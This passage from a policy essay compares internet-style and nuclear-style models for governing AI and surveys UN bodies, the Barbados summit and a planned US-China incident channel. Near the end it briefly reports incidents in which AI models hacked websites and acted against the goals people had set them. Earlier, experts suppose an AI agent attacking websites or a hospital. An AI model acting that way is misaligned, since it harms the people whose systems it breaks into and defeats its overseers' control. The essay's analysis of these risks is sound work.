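Komaitis, who wants to respond to the Hugging Face attack by keeping the internet open, doubts that AI can inherit that openness. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty (freedom from interference) and positive liberty (the ability to direct one's own life). He argues that the early internet's design supported both. People didn't need permission to connect a computer or publish a page, and anyone who disliked a service could leave it or build another. Large platforms later closed off much of this, but the open protocols underneath still offered a way out.

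Komaitis thinks the most powerful AI systems offer no such way out. They depend on data, chips and expertise that the public can't get, and the companies that own the systems make the important choices. Software that ranks information can hide dissenting views before anyone sees them, which reduces negative liberty. People who let a system write, remember and choose for them lose positive liberty. He puts the probability that AI will do democracy more good than harm at "effectively zero".

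That is far too confident for a forecast about a technology whose uses are still changing. It is also slightly unfair to compare the internet's protocols with AI companies' products. Google's search engine was never open in this sense either, because Google keeps its ranking method secret. The closest AI equivalent of a protocol may be the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and anyone may use.

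Komaitis accepts that open models and models that run on a person's own computer can give users more control, but he treats them as exceptions. They are fairly large exceptions, given that China's downloadable GLM-5.2 was only months behind the frontier. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can adapt it but can't afford to train its successor, so they still depend on a company to release the next one. By contrast, someone in 1996 who disliked every web host could run a web server at home.

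Komaitis's argument is a problem for Mueller, who treats AI as one more function of the digital ecosystem. If Komaitis is right, one part of that ecosystem can spread power while another concentrates it, and rules that suit the internet may protect the strongest AI companies from interference. The future he describes, in which people gradually hand over their judgment, is also very close to the gradual disempowerment that some existential-risk researchers fear, although he says the danger is not a robot uprising.

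### ICANN as a template

ICANN can make rules because it controls something people need. A company that wants to run a top-level domain has to sign ICANN's contract, since a domain outside the common root reaches almost nobody. An AI body without a similar resource could write excellent rules on testing, but developers could ignore them without consequence. A government could make developers comply by requiring a licence, but then the government would hold the power over them, not the AI body.

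Market access is one possible substitute. allAfrica reports that at a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, President Macron of France argued that countries should open their markets only to those who accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency. The European Union might be able to insist on such terms because it has about 450 million people, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000, and a company could stop selling there.

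ICANN's open procedures don't guarantee that its decisions benefit a wide range of people. By August 2026 it had received more than 1,600 applications for new top-level domains, according to DENIC. One group submitted 316 of them, nearly a fifth, while only 56 had support from the programme that helps applicants with the cost. The standard fee of $227,000 per application probably explains much of this.

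Kleinwächter takes a more favourable view of self-governance. AFRINIC, the African address registry, lost its board during a long legal fight, but it has an elected board again and will have a new chief executive in January 2027. He concludes that the internet's institutions can manage a crisis without outside interference. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which the African Union and the government of Mauritius both intervened. The registry did recover, but courts and governments were heavily involved.

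Internet-style governance still looks promising for narrower tasks in AI. Agents from different companies increasingly use the same websites and tools, and websites need a reliable way to check what an agent's owner has authorised it to do. Developers would benefit from a shared standard for this, as they did from the Model Context Protocol. An authorisation standard wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model, but it might make agents built on that model easier to trace and block.

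### The nuclear alternative

People who stress catastrophe often prefer the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, and a month later UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. Governments run the IAEA through a 35-member board, and the agency's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons.

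Nuclear inspectors have something definite to measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, allowing for losses in production. AI has no comparable figure, because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. Inspections can fail even with good measurements. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared.

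The IAEA has also done little to restrain the strongest states. The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and most inspections take place in other countries. Guterres said in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, so those two countries would have to accept the closest inspection from an AI agency.

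Many developing countries dislike the nuclear precedent. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's digital policy negotiations, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some of them suspected "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, as they felt had happened with nuclear power. The IAEA tried to answer that complaint by offering help with civilian nuclear technology alongside inspections. The Barbados summit proposed a similar exchange. Participants wanted independent checks on powerful models and regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

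### What governments have built since 2024

Governments have created neither an ICANN nor an IAEA for AI. They have mostly created places to talk.

| Process | Who may speak | Who decides | Is existential risk on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Governments, after consulting others | Governments, in the UN General Assembly | Not by name; it refers to safe and trustworthy AI |
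| Internet Governance Forum (permanent since 2025) | Anyone | Nobody, since it makes no binding decisions | Only if participants propose a session on it |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2026) | 40 appointed experts | The experts, on what their reports contain | Catastrophic harm is, among many other subjects |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2026) | Governments, companies, civil society and researchers | Nobody, since it makes no binding decisions | Indirectly, through the panel's report |
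| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments | The two governments | Loss of human control is; extinction is not named |

In September 2024, the UN adopted the Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that called for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Dwan recalls that AI safety met considerable resistance during the negotiations and that agreement on its importance is very recent.

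A UN review in December 2025 made the Internet Governance Forum permanent through Resolution 80/173, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya to reclaim Global stage as host of 2026 Internet Governance Forum* (2026). The next meeting is due in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, says the organisers expect more than 9,000 people from over 165 countries. APC plans to discuss internet shutdowns, violence against women online and the views of poorer countries on AI. ICANN will concentrate on access in more languages and on how internet governance works, according to CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026*. Neither organisation lists extinction as a priority.

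The scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, is more receptive to concerns about extinction-level danger. In a statement released with the panel's first report in July, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. But the report covers seven subjects, including education, jobs, child safety and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so Bengio's statement doesn't mean that the panel has adopted the existential-risk framing.

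The UN's AI panel has to be independent enough for scientists to trust it and political enough for governments to use it. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance the two. The panel has already lost the support of the United States, which voted against appointing its members in February 2026, CircleID reports. A White House official said that month that Washington "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

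The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That is an improvement on the Seoul Declaration, which listed ten leaders and the European Union, but participants in the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. The UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will lead preparations for a second meeting on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

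DENIC reports that other new bodies give non-state groups a smaller role. Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July, and its treaty gives these groups no role. The organisation had 38 members by the end of August, none of them Western. On 2 July, the International Telecommunication Union announced an AI commission whose members include executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission says it supports multistakeholder governance, but it has no civil society representatives.

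At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wants shared testing methods, independent evaluation of powerful models and reports of serious incidents. The request isn't binding, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support it. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December.

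### A hotline between rivals

The United States and China prefer to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

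Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would first require each government to make its own companies report incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Others quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentioned an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, or a fault in the systems that control nuclear weapons. None of the experts expected comprehensive rules for AI.

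Presidents Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

The dialogue is very different from internet-style governance because neither users nor companies take part. That may be appropriate for an emergency between two armed states. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, officials would need to reach their counterparts within minutes, and an open mailing list would be of little use.

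### Did fear of extinction bring the state back?

Governments began seeking more control over the internet long before the existential-risk warnings of 2023, so those warnings did not start the push. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* notes that a UN committee has discussed cybersecurity since 1999, and connects the recent turn towards national security with the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and elsewhere. DENIC reports that Russia still wants governments to oversee the internet's critical resources, and has said it would raise the matter again at a UN telecommunications conference in November 2026. Other states made similar demands at the world summit more than twenty years ago.

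American controls on AI chips also came before the two open letters. The United States imposed the first broad restrictions on China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and justified them mainly by China's military use of computing. Fear of advanced AI may have had some influence, because several officials involved had worked at a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy helped to found. But rivalry with China would probably have been enough to bring about these controls. It would probably have been enough for the November 2026 restrictions too, since Bessent defended America's lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models.

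The United States is the hardest case for anyone who blames the existential-risk framing, because its government has given intelligence agencies a larger role in AI while rejecting the global institutions that people who fear extinction usually want. Many of the countries behind the Shanghai organisation seem to be motivated instead by a desire to obtain AI without depending on American companies.

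Fear of AI had more influence on the UN's work in the second half of 2026. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries, about 70% of the UN's 193 members, mentioned AI at that year's General Assembly, up from about 50 (26%) in 2025 and three in 2017. He said that the Barbados summit grew out of concern over incidents in which models had hacked websites and acted against the goals people had given them. His figures leave out 2018 to 2024, so they can't be used to judge the effect of the 2023 extinction warnings. The countries that mentioned AI were also not necessarily asking for state control of it.

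At the Barbados summit, Guterres cited warnings from leading developers about potential existential risks, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Digital sovereignty doesn't explain that request very well, and it explains even less well why the United States and China plan to compare safety tests. A government that only wanted to beat its rival would have little reason to help that rival test its models.
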